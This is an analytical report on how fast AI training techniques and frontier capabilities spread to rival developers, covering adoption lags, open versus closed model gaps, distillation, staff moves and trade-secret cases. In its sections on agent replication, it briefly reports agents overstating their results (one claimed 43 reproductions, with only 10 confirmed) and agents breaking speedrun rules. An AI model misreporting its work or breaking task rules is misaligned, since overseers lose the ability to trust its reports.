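The table gives three dates for each technique. Publication is the first public description, in a paper, a blog post or code. An independent implementation is public code from outside the original team. Because anyone can post code, the table gives a date by which such code existed. Adoption is when another developer releases a model with at least 5 billion parameters that uses the technique.

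Grouped-query attention lets several attention heads share one set of keys and values, while DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention compresses the keys and values. The Chinchilla rule, from Hoffmann and colleagues, describes how to balance model size and data. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) descends from REINFORCE. The model writes several answers to the same question, and the group's average reward serves as the baseline, so developers don't have to train a second network to estimate it.

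| Technique | Publication | Independent code by | Adoption by another developer | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023, Google | July 2023 | Llama 2 (Meta), July 2023 | 2 |
| Rotary position encoding | March 2021, Jianlin Su | April 2021 | GPT-J (EleutherAI), June 2021 | 3 |
| Muon | October 2024, Keller Jordan | February 2025 | Moonlight (Moonshot AI), February 2025 | 4 |
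| GRPO | February 2024, DeepSeek | January 2025 | Qwen2.5-Math (Alibaba), September 2024 | 7 |
| FlashAttention | May 2022, Stanford | October 2022 | LLaMA (Meta), February 2023 | 9 |
| Multi-head latent attention | May 2024, DeepSeek | September 2024 | Moonlight (Moonshot AI), February 2025 | 9 |
| Chinchilla rule | March 2022, DeepMind | Not needed | LLaMA (Meta), February 2023 | 11 |
| Sparse mixture of experts | January 2017, Google | 2019 | Wu Dao 2.0 (Beijing Academy of AI), June 2021 | 53 |

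The lags depend on which models count as adopters and, even more, on the starting date. Counting only models with more than 100 billion parameters would raise the lag from 3 to 13 months for rotary encoding (Google's PaLM) and from 4 to 9 months for Muon (Moonshot's Kimi K2). Grouped-query attention refines multi-query attention, which dates from November 2019. Measuring from that date would raise Meta's lag from 2 months to 44.

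Release dates also overstate how long developers took to adopt a technique. Meta reported that it spent about five months developing the LLaMA models, so it must have started within about six months of the Chinchilla paper. The largest LLaMA model had 65 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 21 tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's 20.

### Why some techniques spread within months

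Techniques spread fastest when developers can test them with little effort and compute. Rotary position encoding takes a few lines of code and helps even in small models. Developers can convert an existing model to grouped-query attention with about 5% of its original pretraining compute. Applying the Chinchilla rule, by contrast, requires a new training run, usually with more text than before.

Released code helps, but a developer with strong engineers can adopt a technique quickly without it. FlashAttention came with working code and gives the same result as ordinary attention, so trying it carried little risk. It still took nine months to reach a model in the table, LLaMA, which used only its method for the backward pass, the part of training that computes gradients. Alibaba used GRPO before Hugging Face's popular training library supported it. Adding GRPO is a small change for a developer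 that already has its own reinforcement-learning code.

Some techniques help only in large models or on long texts. Meta used grouped-query attention only in the two larger sizes of Llama 2, where storing keys and values takes the most memory. Multi-head latent attention has spread gradually since its first adoption. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) compares ten open-weight releases from January and February 2026. Kimi K2.5, GLM-5 and Ling 2.5 used latent attention, while MiniMax M2.5 kept plain grouped-query attention. GLM-5's developer, Z.ai, adopted latent attention 21 months after it was published, so one rival can adopt a technique long before most others do.

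Eight hand-picked cases cannot show how much each of these factors matters. Techniques that were easy to test usually also ran well on ordinary graphics cards, and the technique that took longest to be adopted faced nearly every obstacle.

### Muon: from a speedrun to a trillion parameters

Muon first appeared in the NanoGPT speedrun, and the record table in *modded nanogpt* dates its entry to October 4, 2024. At $3 per chip-hour, a 25-minute run on eight chips costs about $10, so almost anyone could check the result. Muon was also easy to try. Jordan writes in *Muon optimizer* that someone replacing a well-tuned AdamW should need to tune only Muon's step size.

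Muon's success in a model with 124 million parameters did not show that it would work in a large one. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) at Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that develops the Kimi models, investigated this in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*. They found that Muon's advantage shrank as they trained larger models on more tokens, and made two changes to restore it.

The first change was to add weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Without it, some weights kept growing until 16-bit arithmetic could no longer represent them precisely enough. In a test on an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Muon with weight decay reached a lower loss than either the original Muon or AdamW.

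The second change corrected the size of the updates. For a weight matrix with A rows and B columns, the typical entry in Muon's update (its root mean square) is

1/√max(A, B)

A matrix whose longer side is 1,024 gets updates with typical entries of 1/32, while one whose longer side is 16,384 gets updates with typical entries of 1/128. Liu and colleagues multiplied each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B), where A and B are the matrix's dimensions. This makes the typical entry 0.2 for every matrix, close to what AdamW produces, so developers could reuse the step size and weight decay they had already tuned for AdamW.

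Muon also fits poorly with the usual way of dividing training among chips. AdamW lets each chip update its own slice of a matrix, but Muon needs the whole matrix, so the chips first have to gather the slices. Liu and colleagues wrote and released code for this. They estimated that Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training compute, a larger saving than later retests found. They then used Muon to train Moonlight, a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so its training took roughly 10^23 FLOP.

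Doubts remained about using Muon on even larger models. *Dion* (2025) estimated that Muon's calculations for the feed-forward matrices would take about 24 seconds per step for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3 405B. In theory the overhead was only 0.5%, but in existing code many chips repeated the same work.

Moonshot used Muon for Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, in July 2025. Training needed one more fix, which rescales the query and key weights when attention scores grow too large. The speedrun contributor varunneal also lists GLM-4.5, another large Chinese model from that summer, among the early adopters. DeepSeek followed in 2026, about 18 months after Muon's first speedrun record. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained with Muon on 33 trillion tokens, and reports that Muon made training faster and more stable.

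Meanwhile, engineers reduced Muon's overhead. In Nvidia's tests on its GB300 chips, switching from AdamW to Muon lowered the rate of useful model computation by about 2% for Kimi K2 and 4% for a smaller Qwen model. *DMuon* (2026) reports training steps within 2% of AdamW's time on average. PyTorch, a widely used library, now includes both Jordan's and Moonshot's versions of Muon. Small teams can test Muon themselves. One that builds Portuguese-language models compared the two optimizers on about 25 billion tokens, then adopted Muon for most of its models' weights (*Tucano 2 Cool*, 2026).

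Developers adopted Muon before there was a full theory of it. Several of the largest open-weight models had already used it by August 2026, when *On MUON optimization* (Do, Dereich and Jentzen) proved that on one simple problem with skewed data, Muon fails to converge to the exact solution for almost every batch size, though larger batches make the error smaller. Developers also keep changing it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) applies Muon's update to each attention head separately and reports better results than with the original version.

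Another component of DeepSeek-V4 needed a similar fix before developers could use it at scale. Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance published in September 2024, split the residual path into several parallel streams and mix them at every layer. DeepSeek found that stacking many such layers often made training unstable. It therefore required every entry of the mixing matrix to be non-negative, and every row and column to sum to one, so that repeated mixing cannot amplify the signal. For both techniques, developers spent much of the time between publication and adoption making the idea work in a larger model.

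### Mixture of experts: an idea that waited decades

The sparse mixture of experts, published by Shazeer and colleagues in 2017, came 26 years after the 1991 form and took more than four more years to reach a major model outside Google. In the 1991 design, doubling the number of experts roughly doubled the computation. The sparse version avoided this increase by using only some of the experts for each input, but extra parameters are useful only with enough data to train them. Shazeer and colleagues noted that earlier work on such selective networks had used datasets of at most 600,000 images.

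Running only a few experts also creates problems for the hardware. If a batch contains b tokens and the gate sends each one to k of n experts, the average expert receives

k × b/n

tokens. With 100,000 tokens and 2 of 256 experts, that is about 780. Chips work efficiently on large batches, so the small share for each expert wastes capacity unless developers combine tokens from many chips. Sending tokens to the chips that hold their experts then takes network bandwidth.

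Training can also go wrong when the gate favors some experts early. Those experts get more training and improve, so the gate favors them even more, while the others remain nearly useless. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use of the experts. The problem persists, judging by the title of *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026).

Google was well placed to deal with these problems because it had large datasets, its own TPU chips and the software to connect them. In January 2021 it released a paper describing the Switch Transformer, which had up to 1.6 trillion parameters. The paper attributed the method's limited use until then to complexity, communication overhead and unstable training.

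Another obstacle, which a team centered at Tsinghua University identified in March 2021, was that the only existing system for trillion-parameter mixtures of experts depended on Google's chips and software. The team released FastMoE, which runs on graphics cards with PyTorch, and the Beijing Academy of AI used it for Wu Dao 2.0 three months later. The short interval suggests that the lack of code for common hardware had been a serious barrier. But compute budgets had also grown greatly since 2017, and the method's advantage appears to increase with scale, so better code was probably not the only reason for its adoption.

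Wider adoption took longer. The French company Mistral released the open-weight model Mixtral in December 2023, almost seven years after the sparse design appeared. By early 2026, eight of the ten releases in Raschka's comparison were mixtures of experts, and the two exceptions had only about 3 billion parameters. DeepSeek-V4 keeps DeepSeek's 2024 version of the method with minor changes. Its first few layers choose experts by a fixed rule based on the token's identity, an idea that researchers at Facebook published in 2021 and most developers had passed over.

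### What these lags miss

We can measure adoption only where developers disclose their methods. According to Do and colleagues, the highest-scoring models with a disclosed optimizer all used AdamW, Muon or a variant of Muon, and Muon and its variants were heavily overrepresented. A developer that doesn't disclose its methods may have adopted Muon before Moonshot did, in which case the four-month lag overstates how long adoption took.

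According to press reports from 2023, GPT-4 was a mixture of experts, but OpenAI has not confirmed this. If the reports are right, OpenAI had trained a model with this method by August 2022, well over a year before Mixtral was released.

The table also leaves out techniques that nobody adopted, because it starts from ones that are famous for having spread. Adoption in recent years looks faster than it should because slower techniques have not had time to spread. By December 2026, a method published at the start of 2025 could have a measured lag of at most 23 months. If it is going to take four years, as the sparse mixture of experts did, it is still missing from any such table.

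Some methods are never described in a paper. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* notes that many of the latest improvements had not appeared outside the project's code repository. Anyone who follows the project can copy them, but a search of research papers would not find them.

### Can others rebuild a method from its paper?

Before developers can test a method, someone has to turn its description into working code. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) tried to do this for 255 papers without looking at the authors' code, and succeeded with 162 (64%). Success meant reproducing most of a paper's claims, as *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (2023) explains. The rate reflects one researcher's skills and choice of papers, so it is only a rough estimate for the field.

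Raff's second study, *Research Reproducibility as a Survival Analysis* (2020), examined how long reproduction takes instead of only whether it succeeds. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can include cases where the event has not happened yet. It would also suit adoption lags, because a technique that nobody had adopted after two years would be recorded as a lag of more than two years instead of being left out of the data.

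AI agents now do some of the work of replicating published techniques. In 2025 Giulio Starace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced PaperBench, a benchmark in which agents try to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch, without the authors' code. The papers' authors helped write the grading criteria. The best agent tested scored 21%. On a subset of three papers, machine learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work, compared with 27% for OpenAI's o1.

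In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) set a stricter test by asking agents to reproduce one central number from a paper. They took 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, chose the target result and the allowed error in advance, and gave each of four agents one attempt per paper. A separate AI model checked the logs, so an agent could not succeed by copying the published number.

| What the papers' authors released | Best agent's success rate |
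|---|---|
| Code, data and trained weights | 41% |
| Code and data, but no weights | 27% |
| No code | 15% |

The three groups contain different papers, so the drop from 41% to 15% does not measure the effect of code alone. Still, the agents' most common error is consistent with missing code contributing to the drop. In 63 of the 400 attempts, an agent wrote the method itself and never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. Successful agents usually ran the paper's original code. Missing code is less common than it used to be. Among the 687 papers that Salunkhe and colleagues classified from a wider sample, only 13% had usable public data but no code.

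These rates understate what the best agents can do, because Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini to save money. Some failures may also be due to problems in the papers. In 76 attempts, an agent followed the method faithfully but got a number outside the tolerance, and no human repeated those experiments for comparison.

In the summer of 2026, Hugging Face ran a larger and less controlled test, *Reproducing ICML 2026*, which invited people to use coding agents to reproduce papers from another leading conference. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 participants examined 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, but only 266 papers, or 12%, passed in full. In 23%, at least one claim was false or disputed. Many participants had small compute budgets, so an incomplete result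 often means that nobody ran the full experiment.

### What cheap reimplementation speeds up

Agents make it much cheaper to find out whether a published method is worth a closer look. In experiments by Salunkhe and colleagues, an attempt cost $12 on average and a confirmed reproduction cost $66, including chips. At that price, a developer could try a thousand papers for about $12,000. This would help most with the many papers that nobody outside the original team has tested, and would shorten the time to the first independent implementation.

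Agents' results still need checking. One agent in that study reported reproducing 43 papers, but the audit confirmed only 10 of its attempts. Agents did worst on the experiments with the largest compute allowance, where they reproduced one result in 48 attempts. They used only 6% of that allowance, so more chips alone would not have helped them.

Adopting a technique involves much more than writing code. Suppose a technique takes eight months to reach a rival's model: one month to write the code, two to test it at increasing scale, and five to wait for the next large training run and complete it. If AI agents made the coding instantaneous, the lag would fall only to seven months. Agents that also planned and analyzed the tests could save more time, but the training runs would still take just as long on the same chips.

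Muon's code was public from the start, but Moonshot still had to find out why its advantage faded in larger models. Moonshot's test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly $1,000 of chip time at $3 per chip-hour and 40% of an H100's peak speed. The Moonlight training run took about 200 times as much compute. An AI agent might have suggested weight decay as the fix within minutes, but someone would still have had to pay for the larger runs that confirmed it worked.

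Good judgment about which experiments to run is also still scarce. During its speedrun trials, Prime Intellect had to step in when agents broke the rules or focused too much on one method. Agents that work from papers can rebuild only what the papers disclose, so rivals have to match unpublished advances in other ways.

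## How soon do rivals match an unpublished advance, and by what routes?

Since late 2024, rivals have usually matched a leading language model's benchmark scores within about three to nine months, even when its developer kept the method secret. Earlier leading models stayed ahead for seven months to almost two years, and a shortage of compute was the main reason for the longest delay. These catch-up lags run from when one developer reaches a capability to when another matches it by any means. Rivals can use several routes at once, so a short lag does not prove that a secret method leaked.

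### GPT-3: seven months or 23

GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI described in May 2020, is the best-documented early case. Ben Cottier examined it and eight similar models in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper. Meta's OPT-175B, which was as good as GPT-3 and which outside researchers could download on request, appeared in May 2022, 23 months after the paper.

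Secrecy explains little of that delay, because most of the necessary ideas were public. Cottier identifies compute as the main obstacle, followed by a shortage of engineering skill. He estimates that OpenAI spent about $12 million on GPT-3's final training run and $49 million on all the project's compute, including failed attempts. He estimates that Meta spent about $1.7 million on its final run and $6 million on compute overall, partly because its newer chips were up to six times as efficient. Producing GPT-3's raw text collection cost only about $660,000.

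Meta produced the model in 78 days, including 33 for the training run, and published the paper about four months later. Roughly 16 of the 23 months had therefore passed before the project began. The lag depended mostly on when a company with enough chips decided to try.

DeepMind and Google already had the chips, data and engineers, but in Cottier's view they lacked the insight that a much larger language model would be so useful. Some DeepMind researchers had begun scaling up language models before GPT-3, and its success gave them more support inside the company. Cottier guesses that if OpenAI had published neither GPT-3 nor the scaling laws behind it, another developer would have discovered one or the other about six months later, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months.

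DeepMind published nothing about Gopher until December 2021, so anyone who relied on papers would have thought it took 19 months to catch up instead of seven. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind could have published about nine months earlier, and OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months.

GPT-4 is a closer test of secrecy. OpenAI released it in March 2023 with a technical report that left out the model's size, architecture, data and training method. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, the first rival widely seen as GPT-4's equal, came out a year later.

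### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. The company said it had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through problems step by step, and it published charts in which accuracy rose with both training compute and thinking time. It did not publish the training procedure, and it showed users only summaries of the model's reasoning. OpenAI gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons for hiding the full text.

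The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, with open weights and a paper on the method, on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview. R1 also powered the first consumer chatbot to show its full reasoning, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025). DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by training the pretrained DeepSeek-V3 model on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming. A program rewarded correct answers and the required format, and the training algorithm, GRPO, favored answers that scored above the average for a group of answers to the same problem.

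Over thousands of training steps, the model's success rate on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. OpenAI's September version of o1 had scored 74.4%. To produce the released version, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand worked solutions to make its reasoning readable, then alternated between reinforcement learning and further fine-tuning. R1 scored 79.8%.

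DeepSeek reported that it had tried two more elaborate methods without success: scoring each step of the reasoning, and searching through a tree of possible next steps. Many outsiders had suspected that o1 used one or both. DeepSeek did not need to know OpenAI's recipe to get a similar result, and the two recipes may still differ.

The lag depends on which model R1 had to match. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) combined several benchmarks from this period in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* and found that R1 scored 12.1 points below o1. An updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025, which makes the lag 8.5 months instead of four. By then OpenAI had released o3, a stronger model.

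Others began reproducing R1 within days. A group at Berkeley got a 3-billion-parameter model to check and revise its own attempts at a number puzzle, for less than $30. Matching DeepSeek's results at a larger scale was harder, even with the paper. In *DAPO* (March 2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied plain GRPO to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and reached only 30% on AIME, while DeepSeek had reported 47% for the same base model. They attributed the gap to details missing from the R1 paper.

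Four changes then raised their score to 50% in half as many training steps. One was to discard problems on which the model's answers were all right or all wrong, because every answer's reward then equals the group average, which gives GRPO no training signal. Filling the gaps in a detailed public description took about two months, half as long as DeepSeek had needed to follow o1 without one.

### How far do open-weight models trail?

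Analysts now routinely measure this kind of lag by comparing open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. Using its combined benchmark index, Epoch AI takes the best open-weight model available on each day and finds the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. This test favors open models because an open model counts as level if it wins in at least 5% of many resamples of the benchmark scores.

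NDTV's *US Alleges China's Moonshot Used Anthropic To Build Powerful AI* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute has compared Chinese open-weight models with closed ones. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox, compared them by the length of tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who studies language models, used one fixed version of an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, because the firm often changes its tests. A Japanese report, HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, gives his results.

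| Estimate | Period or date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, many benchmarks | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average; 6 if the open model's score must be higher |
| AI Security Institute, Chinese models | Mid-2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla, length of tasks | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
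| Epoch AI, cybersecurity | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, one fixed index | December 3, 2026 | 93 days |

Raschka's figure also shows how the gap grows between releases. When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it matched a closed model that was 64 days old. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Other open-weight models were further behind at release, with lags of 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 days for Amazon's Ergo.

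Public benchmarks make the gap look smaller than it probably is. A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks found that open-weight models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers are not supposed to see. The most likely explanation is that developers of open-weight models tune them more heavily to public tests or fail to remove test questions from the training data.

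However, the private figure may be somewhat too high. To keep their questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform worse than the originals. Testers also tend to test more closed models, which gives closed models more chances to pass a given score by luck. The larger gap in cybersecurity suggests that the lag also varies by skill.

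Analysts disagree on whether the gap is growing. In the 17-benchmark analysis, it was smallest when R1 came out in January 2025 and has grown since. But yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the gap on the main Artificial Analysis index peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and had shrunk to 2–3.5 months by mid-2026. V3 and R1 came out less than a month apart, so a single release can change the gap by several months.

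Cloutier and colleagues see a steadier pattern, in which open-weight models catch up in each new era in half the time they took in the previous one. The lag was 8.5 months for reasoning models, then 4.8 months for Kimi K2.6 to pass Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first dependable model for long, independent tasks. But they chose the eras and the starting models, and the latest lag becomes six months if the starting point is OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extended another downward trend and got a gap of zero on December 3, 2026. Raschka calculated a gap of 93 days for the same date.

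### Why the gap does not measure the spread of algorithms

A rival can be four months behind with exactly the leader's methods, if it has less compute. Suppose the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year and its software progress adds a factor of 3. Its effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and four months correspond to a factor of

12^(4/12) ≈ 2.3

A rival would trail by four months if it had the same methods and data but 2.3 times less compute, or the same compute but methods and data that were 2.3 times less efficient.

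Real differences in compute are often larger than that. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. If a rival trained its model with a tenth of the leader's compute and was only four months behind, it would have to use that compute more than four times as effectively. It could have excellent methods, but it could also have trained on the leader's outputs, tuned its model to the benchmarks, or benefited from the leader's delay in releasing its own model.

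A company may release a model long after it finishes training it. Cloutier and colleagues note that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. Claude 3 Opus matched GPT-4 a year after that release, which was about 19 months after the training ended. A company that is four months behind the best public model may therefore be much further behind the best unreleased one.

Developers also decide whether and when to release their models' weights. A RedMonk analysis summarized in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) finds that developers generally wait longer than they used to between announcing a model and releasing its weights, and that the reasons for the delay have shifted from safety reviews to business. Meta, once the leading American developer of open-weight models, kept the weights of its Muse Spark model private in April 2026.

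If Meta had released Muse Spark's weights, the gap between open-weight and closed models would have shrunk without any method spreading further. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, about the same as Claude Opus 4.6, which was two months old. Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model of that month, scored 151.6, a level that closed models had passed by November 2025. Releasing Muse Spark's weights would therefore have cut the gap from about five months to about two.

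### Mansfield's survey of industrial secrets

Companies struggled to keep technical secrets well before machine learning. The economist Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms in 13 industries for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals typically learned of a firm's decision to develop a major new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and they generally knew in detail how it worked within about a year of its completion.

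The firms said that information leaked through many channels, including engineers who changed jobs, informal contacts, conferences, suppliers, customers, patent applications and reverse engineering. Processes leaked more slowly than products, probably because a rival can buy and dismantle a product but cannot see inside a factory. In machine learning, the training recipe resembles a process and the finished model is the product.

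Learning how something works is only part of copying it. An earlier study of 48 innovations by Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitation took, on average, about 70% of the time and 65% of the money spent on the original. By either standard, lags of three to nine months between language models are short. But a rival can match a model's scores without learning the leader's method, so Mansfield's figures do not correspond exactly to catch-up lags.

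### Independent rediscovery

Rivals often work on the same idea before the leader demonstrates it. DeepSeek had published GRPO seven months before o1 appeared, and by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on giving models more computation per answer, according to Cloutier and colleagues. Moonshot AI published a reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, on the same day as DeepSeek's R1 and reported results comparable to o1's. Both models relied on reinforcement learning without tree search, and both appeared within about four months of o1.

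This was not fully independent, since OpenAI had announced that large-scale reinforcement learning worked and had shown that the results kept improving with compute. A company with dozens of promising ideas can test only a few at full scale. If it knows which one has already succeeded, it can skip the others, even if it has to work out every detail itself. DeepMind and Google had received the same kind of signal about larger models from the GPT-3 paper.

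Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* describes R1 as an unusually quick change of direction and Kimi K3, from July 2026, as good execution on known areas such as data, architecture and training environments. Rivals can plausibly rediscover an advance faster when it depends on one simple idea than when it depends on hundreds of small choices, but no one has measured the difference.

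### Staff moves

Employees who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. Former OpenAI employees, including Tom Brown, first author of the GPT-3 paper, founded Anthropic in 2021. By that December, the company had described a 52-billion-parameter language model. Its founders already had experience with large training runs, and Cottier identified the need for such experience as the second main obstacle to matching GPT-3.

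In a more recent case, Meta's Llama 4 models disappointed in April 2025. That summer, Meta hired a group of researchers from OpenAI, including several who had worked on reasoning models. Less than a year later it released Muse Spark, which trailed the best closed models by only a few months. Meta also spent heavily on data centers and bought 49% of the data-labeling company Scale AI, so we cannot tell how much the new staff contributed.

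Many of the leading developers are based in California, where state law voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor but still protects trade secrets. Hiring a rival's employees is an expensive way to acquire knowledge, however, and each person usually knows only part of a recipe.

### Papers and released weights

Much of what followers need is public, and many Chinese developers still publish their methods in detail. Moonshot AI, for example, described a change to the residual connection before using it in Kimi K3. The new version lets later layers give different weights to the outputs of earlier blocks instead of simply adding them up. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, this version matched the standard design with 20% less training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25.

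Methods can therefore flow from followers to leaders too. A closed developer can adopt Moonshot's technique without publishing anything in return.

Others can use released weights to continue training a model and to learn the number and size of its layers, its type of attention and its number of experts. The weights do not reveal the training text, the schedule of step sizes or the experiments that failed. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, none of which included the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

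Supporting code can spread separately from the model. OpenAI did not release the software it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia published a substitute, Megatron-LM, which Meta used to train OPT-175B. Rethink Priorities calls this a diffusion cascade, in which the spread of datasets, tools and smaller models makes it easier to reproduce a large unreleased model.

American companies have become more guarded about their AI work. The Washington Post reported in May 2023 that Google had told its researchers to publish AI work only after turning it into products. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back strategic papers on generative AI for six months. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers on what they disclose, fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the criteria also changed.

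The techniques that spread fastest after publication reached other developers' models within two to four months. Delaying publication of such a technique by six months would therefore more than double the time before rivals can use it, if they have no other way to get it. The delay matters less if rivals are already close to finding the method themselves.

### Distillation through public interfaces

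A rival can distill a stronger model without its weights or training recipe, by training its own model on answers collected through the public interface. Such interfaces usually return only text, not the probability the model gave to every possible token, so the rival learns less from each answer than the model's owner could. The rival copies the model's behavior without finding out how the original developer produced it.

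Training on a stronger model's answers can work better than rediscovering the method, at least for smaller models. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model scored 47.0% on AIME. When DeepSeek fine-tuned the same model on answers from R1, it scored 72.6%. The fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*). AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* gives Anthropic's figures for each company.

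| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Tool use, coding and multi-step reasoning |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Coding and coordinating tools |

The 16 million exchanges could matter a great deal in post-training but not in pretraining. At an assumed 5,000 tokens each, they would contain 80 billion tokens, about 0.25% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V4. But they are 20 times the 800,000 examples DeepSeek used to distill R1 into smaller models. DeepSeek's own share of the exchanges is less than a fifth of that 800,000, so it is unlikely to explain much of the company's progress unless Anthropic missed most of the accounts.

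The dispute grew in July 2026, when Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3. The Chinese embassy called the accusation "entirely unfounded", as The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable* reports. Kratsios did not publish the evidence with the accusation.

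Moonshot would have had little time to distill Fable. Anthropic released Fable to the public on June 9, little more than five weeks before Moonshot unveiled K3, and the US government had it withdrawn for part of that time. Moonshot could hardly have pretrained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in those weeks, so Fable's outputs could have helped mainly with post-training. Moonshot could also have used earlier Claude models, as Anthropic had alleged in February.

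Distilled models may also be weaker than their scores suggest. The US State Department argued in an April cable, quoted by The Standard, that these models perform comparably on selected benchmarks but don't match the original system's full performance. The US government has an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with the wider gap on private tests.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks people overstate the role of distillation. Developers now train models in reinforcement-learning environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. Leading American companies pay suppliers very large sums for new environments, and followers, often in China, buy them later at a steep discount. These purchases give followers practice material similar to the leader's, but not the leader's outputs or training method. Suppliers were also among the channels Mansfield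 identified.

### Theft and trade-secret suits

Court cases provide the best-documented evidence of deliberate theft, though the stolen material has not always concerned training methods. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for copying thousands of pages about Google's AI chips and the systems that link them into supercomputers. Such documents could help a rival run more computation, but would not necessarily reduce the FLOP it needs.

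The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into an internal forum where OpenAI employees discussed the design of the company's technology. The hacker got in in early 2023 but did not reach the systems on which OpenAI built its models. Access to discussions may be enough to copy a training method, because a useful trick can fit into a few sentences, whereas the weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more.

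Staff moves can also lead to accusations of theft. In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, a former engineer, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before taking a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had hired xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. A judge dismissed the first version of that complaint in February 2026 because it did not adequately allege that OpenAI itself had acquired or used the secrets.

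None of these cases shows that a rival's model improved because of a stolen training method. This is only weak evidence that such theft is rare, since a successful thief would hide it and the victim might never find out. Without a demonstrated case, nobody can estimate how much theft affects the typical lag.

### Can rivals copy data more easily than training tricks?

Dwarkesh Patel argued in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, that data is the main driver of progress. He says rivals can distill data through public interfaces, but cannot get hyperparameters, training tricks or small architectural changes that way. If those were responsible for most progress, he argues, followers would be further behind than the four months Epoch AI had measured.

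The argument holds only if training tricks spread slowly by every route, not just through public interfaces. They can also spread through papers, new employees and independent work, and followers may not need the same tricks if they find others that work as well. The four-month figure may also partly reflect benchmark tuning, which would make followers look closer than they are.

The o1 case is a problem for Patel's argument. OpenAI hid the full reasoning, which would have been the most valuable data to copy, and DeepSeek still trained a comparable model within months. Patel could reply that reinforcement learning also produces data, because the model generates many attempts and a program selects the good ones. But in that case DeepSeek made its own data and had to find a method for making it.

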